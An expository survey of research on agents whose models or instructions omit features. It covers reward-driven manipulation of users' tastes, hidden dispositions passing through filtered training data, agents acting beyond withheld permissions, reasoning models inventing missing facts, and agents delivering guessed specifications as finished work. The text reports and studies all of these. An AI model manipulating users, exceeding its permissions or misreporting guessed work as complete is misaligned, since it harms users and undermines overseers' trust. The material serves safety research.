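Leaving the feature out of the reward isn't enough to stop the agent from influencing it, because doing so may still increase the reward indirectly. Suppose a recommender earns a point per click. A balanced article gets 6 clicks today and leaves the reader's tastes unchanged, which leads to 5 clicks tomorrow. An inflammatory article gets 4 clicks today but makes the reader's tastes more predictable, which leads to 10 clicks tomorrow. The recommender picks the inflammatory article because it earns 14 points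 in total rather than 11, even though its reward doesn't directly depend on tastes.

A path-specific objective scores each action as though the delicate state had developed the way it would after some default action:

score(a) = U(a, Z(ā)).

U is the total reward, a is the action being considered, ā is the default action, and Z(ā) is the course the delicate state would take after the default. If the default leaves tastes unchanged, the inflammatory article scores 4 + 5 = 9 and the balanced one still scores 11. The recommender no longer gains anything by changing what people like. It can still observe their tastes and choose articles to suit them.

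Farquhar and colleagues point out that the agent may still change the delicate state as a side effect, so their method is safe only if accidental influence is unlikely to do much harm. They compare such a state to a puzzle box, which opens under the right pressure in the right places but withstands fumbling. Experiments also generally can't identify these effects over more than one time step, so the designer needs a causal model of how the state would have developed. Removing the incentive therefore takes more knowledge of the delicate feature than leaving the feature out of the model does.

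### Proxies for an excluded feature

*Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Ortega and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes an incentive to control a feature from an incentive to observe it. Its example of an incentive to observe is a classifier for job applications that should not use a candidate's ethnicity. Deleting the ethnicity field may not stop the classifier from using ethnicity, because other fields carry some of the same information.

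Suppose 1,000 people have applied to a firm, 500 from group A and 500 from group B. 80% of group A and 20% of group B live in the north of the city, and the rest live in the south. The firm hired 60% of applicants from group A and 30% from group B, wherever they lived. It now trains a model on those decisions with the group removed and only the district left. The model learns hiring rates of 54% for applicants from the north and 36% for those from the south.

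| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Hired in the past | 60% | 30% |
| Average score from the new model | 50.4% | 39.6% |
| Invited if the firm invites everyone with a score above 50% | 80% | 20% |

Deleting the group narrows the gap in average scores from 30 percentage points to about 11. But when the firm applies the cutoff, it invites everyone from the north and nobody from the south, which widens the gap to 60 points. Predicting an applicant's group from their district is right 80% of the time. If a second, independent field is equally accurate and gives the same prediction, that prediction is right 94% of the time.

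Exclusions for reliability can fail in the same way. A designer who removes past actions from a robot arm's inputs but keeps past camera images has removed very little information, because the images show what the arm did. A robot that can't see rugs may learn to recognise them by the sound of its wheels and head for them anyway.

Language models can reconstruct withheld facts from scattered evidence. In *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024) trained a model on the distances between well-known cities and a city labeled only with a code number. The model could then identify the city as Paris and answer questions about it, although no training document had named it. Such inferences were unreliable, especially with smaller models and more complicated facts, but they show that a model can still learn a fact after every explicit statement of it has been deleted from the training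 data.

Some exclusions from training data have proved hard to undo. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained language models from scratch on text with hazardous biological material filtered out. These models did as well as unfiltered ones on unrelated tasks. They also resisted extensive attempts to teach them the missing knowledge afterwards, much better than models whose developers had tried to suppress the knowledge after training. But they could still use the information when someone supplied it in a prompt, so a filtered model with a search tool needs other safeguards.

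The two results are compatible. A city's location follows from a few distances, but technical expertise consists of many details that may not follow from anything left in the data. Filtering should therefore work best for knowledge that is hard to derive and worst for single facts connected to many others, like the contents of the basement.

Filtering works less well on a model's dispositions. In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) had a model with a preference, such as a liking for owls, write lists of numbers. They removed anything that referred to the preference, so a designer inspecting the lists would have found nothing else to exclude. A second model trained on the numbers still acquired the preference, although generally only if both models had started from the same base model.

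### Not knowing, not gaining and not acting

The methods described above remove different things, so a designer has to decide which of them the exclusion requires.

| What the designer removes | Example | What can still happen |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of the feature | Filtered training text, a masked dashboard | The agent reconstructs the feature, or affects it without noticing |
| Reward gained through the feature | Path-specific objectives, Q-learning under interruptions | The agent observes the feature, acts on it and changes it as a side effect |
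| Use of the feature in decisions | A rule that hiring must not depend on ethnicity | The agent knows the feature, and proxies for it influence decisions |

A designer can test whether an agent uses a feature directly by changing the feature's value and checking whether the agent's choice changes. Hwang and colleagues' masking method builds such a test into training by penalising a reward that changes when an irrelevant number does. The hiring model would pass this test because it never receives the applicant's group, but it would still invite 80% of one group and 20% of the other. Permissions withheld from a deployed agent also belong in the last row, because the agent may be capable of actions it isn't allowed to take.

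Whether restoring a feature defeats the purpose of leaving it out depends on the case. If the designer wanted the agent not to know a fact, the agent defeats the exclusion just by reconstructing it. A recommender with a path-specific objective does nothing wrong by learning about people's tastes. If a hiring model is given the applicant's group again, whether it complies depends on how it uses the information.

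Sometimes a problem can't be found without the excluded feature. Without the group labels, the firm sees only that it invited half of its applicants. It needs the labels to discover and correct the 60-point gap between the groups' invitation rates. The usual solution is to give the labels to an auditor but not to the hiring model. The auditor can compare the rates and have the model retrained if they differ too much. The labels then influence how the model learns without being an input to any individual decision.

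When designers leave a feature out to prevent harm, someone or something must also still be able to recognise it. Someone has to recognise hazardous text to filter it, and a model that has never seen such text may not notice when a user asks for it. A system with no model of people can't deliberately manipulate them, but it also can't tell when it has frightened or misled someone.

The robot with the hidden rug could be split up in a similar way. One component would plan the route without any information about rugs. Another would detect the rug and add a penalty for dirtying it, but would not influence where the robot goes to make its delivery. This would protect the rug and stop the robot from using it as a landmark. However, if the planner learned from the penalties over many trips, the penalties would gradually reveal where the rugs were, so the designer would have to keep them out of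 the data from which the robot learns to find its destination.

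## Choosing an action when the reason for the omission is unclear

A robot that can't tell why a rug is missing from its model still has to deliver the box. It can cross the rug as its model implies, go around it, ask someone, learn from feedback how much a dirty rug matters, or rely on a person to change the room. The best option depends on the downsides of each and on what the robot can already represent.

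### What each response costs

In the two-route example, the way round the rug takes 14 steps instead of 10, so the detour costs 4. Suppose a dirty rug is a loss of 6 if the designer cares about it and a question costs 0.5 for the interruption. If p is the probability that the designer cares, the expected costs on top of the ten steps are:

- crossing the rug: 6p
- going round: 4
- asking first: 0.5 + 4p

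After asking, the robot goes round only if the rug matters, which adds 4p.

| Probability that the designer cares | Cross | Go round | Ask | Best response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.11 | 0.66 | 4 | 0.94 | Cross |
| 0.5 | 3 | 4 | 2.5 | Ask |
| 0.9 | 5.4 | 4 | 4.1 | Go round |

The first two probabilities come from inverse reward design. They are 0.11 when the designer saw a rug on the training route and could have penalised it, and 0.5 when the training map had no rug.

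With a loss L, a detour penalty d and a question penalty c, the robot should cross when p is below c / (L − d), go round when p is above 1 − c / d, and ask in between. In the original example, these limits are 0.25 and 0.875. For a silk rug with a loss of 100, the lower limit drops to about 0.005, so the robot should ask even if it is almost sure that nobody minds. If the question penalty in the original example is raised above about 1.33, asking is never the best choice, and the robot should cross when p is below two thirds and otherwise go round.

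The robot can reuse an answer on later trips, which makes asking more worthwhile. If every crossing does the same damage and the robot makes ten deliveries at p = 0.11, the total expected loss is 6.6 if it crosses without asking and 4.9 if it asks once, so it should ask after all. Asking is less worthwhile when answers are unreliable. For a single delivery at p = 0.5, the robot should not ask if more than one answer in six is wrong.

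### Locking features until someone gives permission

A cautious agent can leave a feature, such as a rug, unchanged until it has permission to change it. *Minimax-Regret Querying on Side Effects for Safe Optimality* (Zhang, Durfee and Singh, 2018) sorts features into three sets. The agent may change free features, such as its own position, and must never change locked ones. All other features are unknown, and the agent treats them as locked until the user says otherwise. A linear program then finds the best plan that never enters a state where a locked or unknown feature has changed.

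This plan may be very roundabout, so the agent can ask about a limited number of unknown features. To choose which ones to ask about, it first plans as if none of them were locked. In the researchers' example, an agent has to turn off a switch, and the quickest path dirties a carpet. The agent then locks the carpet and plans again, and the new path moves a box and opens a door. It keeps planning with different combinations of locks until no new features turn up. Another box and another door appear in none of these plans, so the agent has no reason to ask about them.

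The agent chooses among the remaining questions by minimax regret. The maximum regret of a question Q is

MR(Q) = max over Q′ and C of [ u(Q′, C) − u(Q, C) ].

The agent asks the question with the smallest maximum regret. A question's regret is how much better the best safe plan would have been if the agent had asked a different question about the same number of features. Its maximum regret is the largest such difference across all the sets of features that the user might actually allow the agent to change. Suppose a robot knows a safe route of 20 steps, but could instead take 10 steps across a rug or 13 through a closed door, and may ask about only one of them. If it asks about the rug, the worst case is that the rug is off limits and the robot takes the 20-step route when the 13-step route through the door was allowed, a regret of 7. Asking about the door has a maximum regret of 10, because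 the door could be off limits when the rug was allowed, so the robot should ask about the rug.

In 1,500 trials on a simulated six-by-six office floor with ten carpets, this algorithm found questions as good as those from an exhaustive search, in much less time. A greedy method did nearly as well when the agent could ask about only one or two carpets. The greedy method fell furthest behind when the agent could ask about four carpets and all ten were relevant.

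The method assumes that the agent knows exactly how its actions change every feature and is unsure only whether the user minds those changes. The researchers kept two edges of the floor free of carpets so that a safe path always existed. Minimax regret doesn't use probabilities, so the robot would treat a carpet with p = 0.11 the same as one with p = 0.9.

*Querying to Find a Safe Policy Under Uncertain Safety Constraints* (Zhang, Durfee and Singh, 2020) covers the case in which the robot knows no safe plan at the start. The robot asks about one feature at a time until it either has a safe plan or can prove that none exists, in which case it stops and tells the user. Each feature has a probability of being free to change. Suppose both routes to a goal require opening the same door, and one also crosses a rug while the other moves a box. The door is free with probability 0.5, and the rug and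 the box with probability 0.6 each. A robot that starts with the rug, because it is more likely to be free, needs 2.24 questions on average. One that starts with the door needs only 1.7, because it can stop asking if the door isn't free, since that rules out both routes.

Finding the best sequence of questions took about 41 seconds per question with 14 carpets. The researchers' two faster methods, which favour questions about features that would rule many plans in or out, needed nearly as few questions and much less computation.

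Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that people may "purposely leave out details" they consider irrelevant or already known to the robot. Their algorithm doesn't infer anything from an omission, but the probabilities it uses could reflect such an inference. For example, a robot that estimates a 0.11 chance that the designer cares about a rug could set the probability that the rug is free to 0.89.

### Putting the task first

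The 2022 box-pushing study by Saisubramanian and colleagues starts from the opposite priority. The robot completes its task almost as well as it can and uses whatever leeway remains to reduce side effects. The leeway, called the slack, is the largest loss on the task that the user accepts. The method has three steps:

1. The robot collects feedback about side effects.
2. It trains a model to predict the penalty for each action, including in states where it has had no feedback.
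3. Among the plans within the slack, it picks the one with the lowest predicted penalty.

The algorithm finds the smallest slack that avoids all side effects by solving the task once with all actions and once without the harmful ones, then subtracting the first result from the second. For the two routes, this is 14 − 10 = 4. If no harmless plan exists, the user has to set the slack.

The researchers compared several kinds of simulated feedback on five 15-by-15 grids. Corrections, in which a person stops the robot and gives it a better action, required the fewest samples. Side effects fell substantially after 500 samples when the robot received either exact penalties for randomly chosen actions or strict approval, which rejected every harmful action. Demonstrations were less reliable because they gave the robot no information about places the demonstrator never went, and because the robot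 treated every difference from its own plan as evidence of harm. Strict approval did worse when every route caused some damage, since it doesn't distinguish mild damage from severe.

All of this required the robot to register the floor type. When the researchers removed the floor type from its state, the robot could learn only whether pushing a box was bad in general, and it became worse at avoiding side effects.

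Ranking the task strictly above side effects also causes problems. With a slack of 4, the robot takes a four-step detour to avoid a stain with a penalty of only 1, but it crosses an heirloom rug if going around it would take five extra steps. Saisubramanian and colleagues limit the method to side effects that are undesirable but not dangerous. They also note that the planner uses all of the slack even when the last part barely reduces side effects.

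### Changing the room

A person can often solve the problem without changing the robot at all. Saisubramanian and Zilberstein (2021), in *Mitigating Negative Side Effects via Environment Shaping*, have the robot show a few of its planned routes to the user, who estimates the damage and picks a change to the room. The best change is the one with the highest value of

reduction in the side-effect penalty − cost of the change.

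The robot plans again in the altered room and repeats the process until the damage is acceptable or no remaining change is worth making.

In the box-pushing simulation, the user could choose among 24 changes. Removing a rug carried a penalty of 0.4 per cell, moving a vase 1, and most other changes, such as laying a protective sheet, 0.2 per cell. Dirtying the rug or breaking the vase carried a penalty of 5. After seeing at most five routes, the user could pick a change that prevented all side effects, even when the robot had no harmless route. Considering only three varied changes instead of all 24 worked about as well and halved the number of changes the robot had to plan for.

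The sheet over the rug doesn't affect the robot's route because the robot's plan doesn't depend on the rug. Saisubramanian and Zilberstein prove that this holds whenever the person changes only features that the robot's policy ignores. The omission that causes the damage also makes this remedy easy to apply, and the remedy works whether the omission is an accidental gap, a simplification or an exclusion.

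However, someone has to watch the robot's routes, foresee the damage and be able to alter the room. The method suits a robot that repeats one task, because a permanent change may get in the way of other tasks or other robots. In a survey about household robots with 180 valid responses, 74% of respondents said they were willing to lay a protective sheet, and 64% of those said they would pay $10 for it, though none of them had to live with the robot.

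### Penalising lost options

If no one is available to give feedback, the robot can try to leave the world in a condition that keeps other options open. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, add a reward for being able to complete tasks that someone might assign later:

r(s) = β D(s) Σ F(i) γ^N_i(s).

N_i(s) is the number of steps the agent needs to reach goal i from state s, F(i) is the probability of that goal, and β is the weight on future tasks. D(s) is 1 when the current task ends and 1 − γ before that. If the agent breaks a vase, it can never reach a goal that involves the intact vase, so it loses that part of the reward.

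This reward creates a new problem by giving the agent a reason to interfere with people. In the researchers' example, a sushi dish on a restaurant's conveyor belt is about to reach a customer, who will eat it. The agent takes the dish off the belt because eating it would make future tasks involving it impossible. To prevent this, the researchers compare the agent with an imaginary one that has done nothing since the start. The agent gets credit for a future goal only once both could have reached it, so it gains nothing by removing the dish.

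The table gives the average number of unwanted events per episode in four of the grid worlds. The last column covers a puzzle with two coins to collect and two boxes in the way, which the agent can push into positions where they get stuck.

| Extra reward | Sushi taken | Vase broken | Box pushed into a corner | Boxes stuck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| For being able to return to the start | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
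| For future tasks | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| For future tasks, compared with doing nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| The same, estimated by a neural network | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.53 |

A reward for reversibility fails in the last two worlds because the task itself can't be undone there. The agent loses that reward whatever it does, so it has no reason to be careful. The exact version of the proposed method ran out of memory on a larger puzzle with three coins, and the neural network still caused about one side effect per episode on that puzzle.

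Attainable utility preservation, introduced by Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, is closely related. It penalises an action according to how much it changes the agent's ability to earn a set of auxiliary rewards. Krakovna and colleagues point out a weakness in the usual version, which compares each action with doing nothing at that step. Suppose an agent opens the front door to go shopping, and the wind will knock over a vase if the door stays open. The agent is penalised when it opens the door. After that, the vase would break if the agent did nothing, so the agent has no incentive to close the door. Comparing its actions with inaction from the start preserves that incentive.

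Neither penalty depends on what anyone wants, so nobody has to label the rug as important. Suppose the rug covers three cells, each clean or dirty, which gives eight possible combinations. A robot that can dirty the rug but not clean it can reach all eight from a clean rug, but only one after crossing all three cells. If every combination is an equally likely future goal, crossing rules out seven eighths of them, whether the rug is silk or an old doormat. However, the agent's state has to record whether the rug is clean. Otherwise the room is in the same state before and after the crossing, and no penalty applies.

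### Reading preferences from the room

Shah and colleagues' method for inferring preferences from intact vases can tell the doormat from the silk rug, provided that someone has been using the room. Shah and colleagues score each set of reward weights θ by how likely it makes the room's present state s₀:

P(s₀ | θ) = Σ P(τ | θ),

where the sum runs over every history τ of a person's actions that ends in s₀. The robot looks for the weights that make s₀ most likely and adds them to the reward it was given.

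*Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020) treats the state of the room as if the person had chosen it. In its example, a robot can reach its goal by a paved path or across a carpet. Suppose the owner once carried a dirty box across the room and had the same two routes. An owner who minds dirt on the carpet would have taken the path with probability 0.88, and one who doesn't mind, with probability 0.02. If the carpet is still clean, the probability that the owner minds rises from 0.5 to 0.98, and the robot should take the path without asking. But if the owner has cleaned the carpet since then or normally uses another door, the clean carpet is only weak evidence that they mind dirt.

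The researchers found this last weakness in their own tests. Their robot broke a vase that stood far from the person's usual path, because even a careless person would never have knocked it over. When the robot didn't know where the person had started, it considered more routes the person might have taken, including some past the vase, and it then avoided breaking it.

The method succeeded in the other test rooms, including some where penalties for change failed. In one room, a toy train ran on batteries, and the robot was rewarded only for reaching a door. The robot inferred from the running train and a missing battery that the person wanted the train to keep going, so it replaced the battery. Agents penalised for change left the battery alone and let the train stop. In another room, a robot penalised for every deviation from the starting state broke a moving train to keep it in place.

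The robot also has to assume how long the person has been active. If it assumes too short a time, it learns little. If it assumes too long, it still learns what to avoid but may conclude that the person doesn't care about tasks they have only just begun. A robot that infers tasks as well as prohibitions might carry out a task nobody assigned it.

### Which responses need the feature

The methods make very different demands on a robot whose model lacks the rug.

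| Response | Does the robot's state need to include the rug? | What else it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Follow the model | No | An omission that really is harmless |
| Lock the feature and ask | Yes | Knowledge of how actions change it, and someone who answers |
| Learn a penalty within a slack | Yes | Feedback, and damage that is tolerable while the robot learns |
| Preserve future tasks or attainable utility | Yes, but nobody has to label it as important | A suitable idea of what happens if the robot does nothing |
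| Read preferences from the room | Yes, as a hand-coded feature | A person whose past actions could have changed it |
| Change the room | No | A person who foresees the damage |

A robot that can't represent a rug at all therefore can't use four of the six responses. A robot whose camera shows the rug can still ask about it without planning around it, if it can describe to the person what it sees.

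### When the designer may have excluded the feature

The calculation so far has assumed that going round the rug only takes extra time. But to go round on its own, the robot has to add the rug to its planning model, which does harm if the designer hid the rug to stop the robot from navigating by it. Suppose the probability that the designer hid it for this reason is 0.2, whether or not the designer minds dirt, and that adding it back would then cause a loss of 20 from later failed deliveries.

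The loss from crossing is still 6p, because crossing leaves the model as it was. The loss from restoring the rug and going round is now 4 + 0.2 × 20 = 8. We assume that if the robot asks the designer and the rug turns out to be excluded, the designer tells it to leave the rug out and cross. The loss from asking is then 0.5 + 4p + 0.4p, where the last term is the extra damage to the rug in those cases.

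| Probability that the designer cares | Cross | Restore the rug and go round | Ask the designer | Ask an owner who doesn't know of the exclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.11 | 0.66 | 8 | 0.98 | 1.38 |
| 0.5 | 3 | 8 | 2.7 | 4.5 |
| 0.9 | 5.4 | 8 | 4.46 | 7.7 |

If deliberate exclusion were impossible, the robot's best choice at p = 0.9 would be to go round the rug without asking. Because exclusion is possible, it should ask, and a probability of just 0.6% is enough to change the best choice. Asking is acceptable where silently restoring the rug to the model isn't, because the planner keeps working without the rug until someone who knows the designer's reasons approves the change.

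The last column shows that it matters whom the robot asks. An owner who minds dirt will tell it to avoid the rug, and the robot will then restore a feature that the designer meant to leave out. At p = 0.5, this makes asking the owner worse than crossing without asking. If the owner instead responds by covering the three cells with a sheet, which the simulation counts as 0.2 per cell, the expected cost is only 0.5 + 0.6p, or 0.8 at p = 0.5, and the feature stays out of the model.

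If the designer left a feature out to keep the agent from knowing something, asking about the omission can't undo what the agent has already learned, but it will alert the designer that the exclusion has failed.

### Obeying an order the robot can't explain

Sometimes a person gives an order that makes no sense under the robot's model. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) studies a robot that treats orders as evidence about what the person wants, and may then do something other than what it was told. The paper proves that if the robot's model is right and the person sometimes gives poor orders, an ideal robot of this kind does better on average than one that always obeys. For example, a self-driving car shouldn't let a child switch it to manual driving by accident.

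A missing feature can reverse this result. Suppose a robot considers only the number of steps and can take a route of 10, 14 or 20 steps. Its owner orders it to take the 14-step route to protect a rug on the shortest one. The robot takes the 10-step route if it thinks the owner likes short routes, and the 20-step route if it thinks the owner likes long ones. It never obeys, because no weight on steps makes the 14-step route the best choice.

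In simulations with ten relevant features, robots that lacked some of them disobeyed too often and could do worse than robots that obeyed blindly. Robots with extra, irrelevant features obeyed more than they should have but still did better than the blindly obedient ones. Milli and colleagues conclude that a robot with too many features is much safer than one with too few. This conclusion applies to the features a robot uses to interpret orders, and a designer who has excluded a feature can't act on it without adding that feature back.

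One proposed test checks whether a robot's model is missing features. The robot obeys its first ten orders and, for each one, checks whether the feature weights that best explain that order alone would have led it to the same action. With adequate features, some set of weights can nearly always explain a single order, so if the actions often differ, the robot probably lacks a feature and continues to obey. In simulation, this test improved results when features were missing and did no harm when none were.

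When the reason for an omission is unclear, obedience has the advantage that a mistaken guess about the designer's motives does no damage. The robot can take the 14-step route without knowing about the rug or restoring it to its model.

### Default rules for silence

A robot also needs a rule for cases in which nobody gives an order or answers its question. Courts have a similar problem when a contract doesn't cover what has happened. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield compare reward functions to contracts and point out that law and shared norms add implied terms to human contracts, so a worker hired to carry boxes will walk around a vase even if the contract doesn't mention vases. They argue that AI systems need a way to draw on the same norms.

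One approach is to fill a gap with what most parties would have agreed on. Ayres and Gertner (1989), in *Filling Gaps in Incomplete Contracts*, argue that courts should sometimes instead choose a term that at least one party doesn't want, called a penalty default, to give that party a reason to speak up beforehand. American sales law has rules of both kinds. Courts supply a reasonable price when a contract leaves it out, but they generally won't enforce a contract that leaves out the quantity, which the parties can state far more easily than a court can work out.

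For household robots, "spare the rugs" is a default meant to match what most owners want. If nine in ten owners mind dirt and having to give an instruction counts as a loss of 0.5, the average loss from instructions is 0.05 per owner under this rule, compared with 0.45 if robots cross rugs unless told otherwise. Forbidding a robot to change any unlisted feature works more like a penalty default. A designer who wants a fast robot has to state which features it may change, and is usually better placed to do so than the robot is to guess.

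A penalty default can't make designers mention something they never thought of, so if they left rugs out by accident, its only benefit is that the rug stays clean while the robot waits. If they meant to keep rugs out of the robot's planning, neither kind of default is safe when the robot has to add rugs to its planning model to follow it. Designers could prevent this by recording a reason next to each deliberate omission, such as "irrelevant to the task" or "do not use". An omission without a note would then probably be an accident.

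### How much caution costs

Strict caution leads to large total losses when a robot encounters many things that its model lacks. Suppose it encounters 100 of them, each with the same possible losses as the rug but only a 2% chance that anyone cares. The expected loss is 12 if the robot ignores them all, 58 if it asks about every one, and 400 if it avoids every one. If one of the 100 is fragile, so that ignoring it when someone cares means a loss of 1,000 instead of 6, the expected loss from ignoring everything rises to about 32. Asking about the fragile object and ignoring the rest reduces it to about 12.5. A robot can therefore save most of its questions for cases of severe or irreversible damage, as long as it can recognise which objects are at risk of it.

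Questions can also cause problems beyond the interruption. In their survey of side effects, Saisubramanian and colleagues warn that feedback may be biased or late, and that methods usually assume people understand the terms the robot uses. Someone who misunderstands a question about a "surface type" may permit something they would otherwise have refused.

People seem willing to tolerate some errors. In Saisubramanian and Zilberstein's survey, 77% of respondents said they would tolerate side effects from a household robot, such as spraying water on a wall while cleaning the floor. For self-driving cars, 88% would tolerate a bumpy ride over potholes, but only 57% would accept hard braking at stop signs. About half said such side effects wouldn't affect their trust in the system. Another 34% for the robot and 43% for the car said their trust might suffer if the problem continued, so people may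 more easily forgive a robot that crosses the rug once than one that keeps doing it.

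## Language-model agents and the gaps in their instructions

A household robot with no variable for rugs can't plan a route around one, even if it suspects its designer would want it to. An agent built on a large language model rarely has this problem. It takes instructions in ordinary language and acts through tools such as a browser, a code editor or a payment system. It has learned from its training text that bleach damages silk, that people don't give strangers their door codes, and that budgets have limits. The gap is instead in its instructions, and the agent has to decide whether it may act on what it already knows.

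### Requirements, facts and permissions

An owner who tells an agent, "Get the living-room rug cleaned this week," may have left out a requirement, a fact or a permission.

| What is missing | In the example | Where the agent can find it |
|---|---|---|
| A requirement | The cleaner must not use anything that damages the rug | Mostly in general knowledge |
| A fact | When someone will be at home to open the door | From the owner, or from the owner's calendar |
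| A permission | Whether the agent may pay $300 with the saved card | Only from someone entitled to give it |

Owners usually leave out requirements they take for granted or have never thought about. Most people would fill such gaps the same way, so general knowledge is a good guide. But it doesn't help the agent work out when this owner is at home, because nothing the agent has read reveals that.

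A permission can be missing for the same innocent reasons, but the owner may also have withheld it, which makes it an exclusion like the hidden rug. An agent that pays because it predicts the owner would approve makes the limit depend on its own judgement. If the owner set the limit because they didn't trust that judgement, the limit no longer works. But no one can list every permission. A cleaner who moves the coffee table to reach the rug doesn't need to ask, and an agent that asked about every such step would be useless. Implied permission is reasonable for routine steps that are easy to undo, and much less so for payments, deletions and messages to other people.

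### Requirements that prompts leave out

*What Prompts Don't Say* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) measured how often language models meet unstated requirements. For each of three tasks (explaining code, giving travel advice and writing product descriptions), the researchers collected 20 plausible requirements, some from real prompts and others proposed by a language model. They kept only requirements that at least one of three human annotators considered important. Each prompt stated ten of the 20, so the researchers could compare how the same model handled a requirement when it was stated and when it wasn't.

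GPT-4o, o3-mini and Llama 3.3 met a requirement 22.6% less often on average when it was left unstated, and 93.1% less often in the worst case. But in 41.1% of cases, the model still met the unstated requirement at least 98% of the time. That share was highest for formatting requirements, such as starting with a summary, at 70.7%. It was 22.9% for requirements that apply only under certain conditions, such as warning travellers about the weather.

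The guesses were also unstable. A model's success at meeting unstated requirements varied more than twice as much from prompt to prompt as its success at meeting stated ones. When the researchers switched to a newer version of the same model, performance dropped by more than 20% on 5.9% of unstated requirements, almost twice the rate for stated ones. One update made GPT-4o 48% less likely to write text that was easy to skim.

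Stating every requirement doesn't solve the problem. The models met a requirement 98.7% of the time when it was the only one in the prompt. With 19 requirements, GPT-4o met each one 85% of the time on average and Llama 3.3 79.7%, so a typical answer missed about three or four. Yang and colleagues therefore used a program to search for the best subset to state. For Llama 3.3, this raised the average score by 3.8 percentage points and shortened the prompts by more than 40%.

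The shorter prompts are simplifications because they leave out requirements that the model meets anyway. They are safe only under the conditions in which someone tested them, including the version of the model.

Given these results, an agent also shouldn't assume that developers chose their omissions with care. Under Grice's maxim of quantity, developers would state only what the model wouldn't otherwise do, but they often stated requirements they could have left out. The models met 65.2% of the requirements from existing developer prompts without being told, well above the average of 41.1%.

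### Answering when a fact is missing

A model can't make up for a missing fact by guessing. In an example from *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025), someone asks how much prednisone to give a dog at 5 mg per kilogram but doesn't mention the dog's weight. A good answer asks for the weight or explains that the dose depends on it. *AbstentionBench* calls any such response abstention, even if it answers part of the question.

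Researchers combined 20 datasets containing more than 35,000 unanswerable questions and tested 20 models on them. Some questions rested on a false premise or had no known answer, while others lacked necessary information. To create more questions with missing information, the researchers deleted everything before the final question in mathematics and science problems. Another language model judged whether each response was an abstention, and its judgments agreed with human labels 88% of the time.

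Results ranged from near-perfect on one set of questions with no known answer to near zero on a set of medical questions. Larger Llama models abstained hardly more often than small ones. Training for step-by-step reasoning made models worse at abstaining. Two reasoning models abstained 24% less on average than the ordinary models they were made from. Abstention fell even in mathematics and science, which the reasoning models had been trained on. Letting one of them reason for longer improved its accuracy on answerable questions, but it abstained on unanswerable ones as often as before or less often.

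In their reasoning, models often wrote that information was missing, then invented it and gave a definite answer. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) likewise reports that reasoning models internally distinguish solvable problems from unsolvable ones but don't abstain. Kirichenko and colleagues suspect that training rewards models for definite answers. A prompt that described when not to answer increased abstention without causing many more needless refusals, but the researchers doubt that it fixes the underlying weakness.

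The models in this study date from 2024 and early 2025, so its rates are weak evidence about current agents. A more recent engineering experiment tests whether newer models ask about missing facts when they have the chance.

### Tagging what the agent assumed

*From Topology-Optimization Brief to Solver-Checked Release* (Yang and Wang, 2026) studies agents that set up problems in topology optimization, a method for finding where to put a limited amount of material so that a part is as stiff as possible. An engineer writes a brief, and the agent turns it into an exact specification of where the part is held, which forces act on it, and which regions must stay solid or empty. A separate program then computes the design. If the agent guesses a force that the brief doesn't give, the program will produce a good design for the wrong problem.

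The researchers wrote 50 briefs. Forty contained all the necessary information, seven lacked a fact that would change the design, and three described impossible problems that the agent should refuse. A scripted program with access to the intended specification answered the agent's questions. The table gives results for GPT-6.1-Sol.

| What the agent could do | Right outcomes out of 50 | Wrong specifications delivered as finished | Questions asked |
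|---|---|---|---|
| Write the specification as text | 37 | 1 | – |
| Use geometry tools, but assume missing facts | 44 | 6 | – |
| The same, and record the source of each value | 42 | 8 | – |
| Use the tools and ask about anything | 50 | 0 | 59 |
| Use the tools, and ask only about values it had tagged as assumed | 47 | 3 | 6 |

The tools helped the agent write valid specifications but also led it to deliver more wrong ones. Of the six wrong specifications in the second row, the agent had guessed a missing fact in five and added supports that nobody requested in the other. One wrong specification led to a part far more flexible than it should have been, and another left the intended load effectively unsupported.

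All six passed thirteen automatic checks, but a specification can be complete and consistent and still describe something nobody asked for. The checks were good at finding problems that couldn't be computed properly, such as a part that nothing holds in place. When the researchers deliberately inserted errors, the checks caught 145 of 148 errors of the kinds they were built to find, but only 21 of 226 that replaced the problem the engineer wanted solved with a different one.

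Recording the source of each value didn't reliably separate good assumptions from bad ones. The agent tagged an assumption in all eight wrong specifications in the third row, but also in most of the right ones. The tags were more useful for limiting questions. When the agent could ask about anything, it asked 45 of its 59 questions about briefs that already contained everything it needed. When it could ask only about tagged assumptions, it asked none about those briefs.

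The last two rows of the table show that, compared with this restraint, free questioning took 53 more questions and prevented three more errors, or about 18 extra questions for each error prevented. If each question counts as a loss of 0.5, as in the earlier rug calculation, free questioning is worthwhile only when an error means a loss of more than about 8.8. It would not be worthwhile for the ordinary rug, with a loss of 6, but it would be for the silk one, with a loss of 100. A difference of three briefs could easily be chance, though, so the ratio is only a rough guide.

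Claude Opus 5.5 asked far fewer questions. When it could ask about anything, it asked seven questions, got 46 briefs right and delivered four wrong specifications. It had guessed a missing load in two of these and mixed up units in the other two, and asking for missing facts wouldn't have prevented the unit errors. When it could ask only about tagged assumptions, it asked five questions and got 47 briefs right, the same score as GPT-6.1-Sol.

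Yang and Wang treat the perfect score as an upper bound, because real engineers may misunderstand a question or not know the answer. The researchers also wrote the briefs themselves and decided which disputed specifications were acceptable.

### Finding the gaps afterwards

If an agent fills a gap without asking, a reviewer can still catch the decision in the finished work. Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *What Did the Agent Actually Do?*, tested how well language models can help with this. For a benchmark called SpecGAP, they took 100 software projects with detailed task documents and deleted 484 requirements from the documents. The code still followed the original requirements. A model acting as a monitor received the code and the shortened document, and had to find important behaviour in the code that the document no longer specified. One deleted requirement was a rule for scoring unanswered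 questions in a test of AI models, where a different rule could have reversed the models' ranking.

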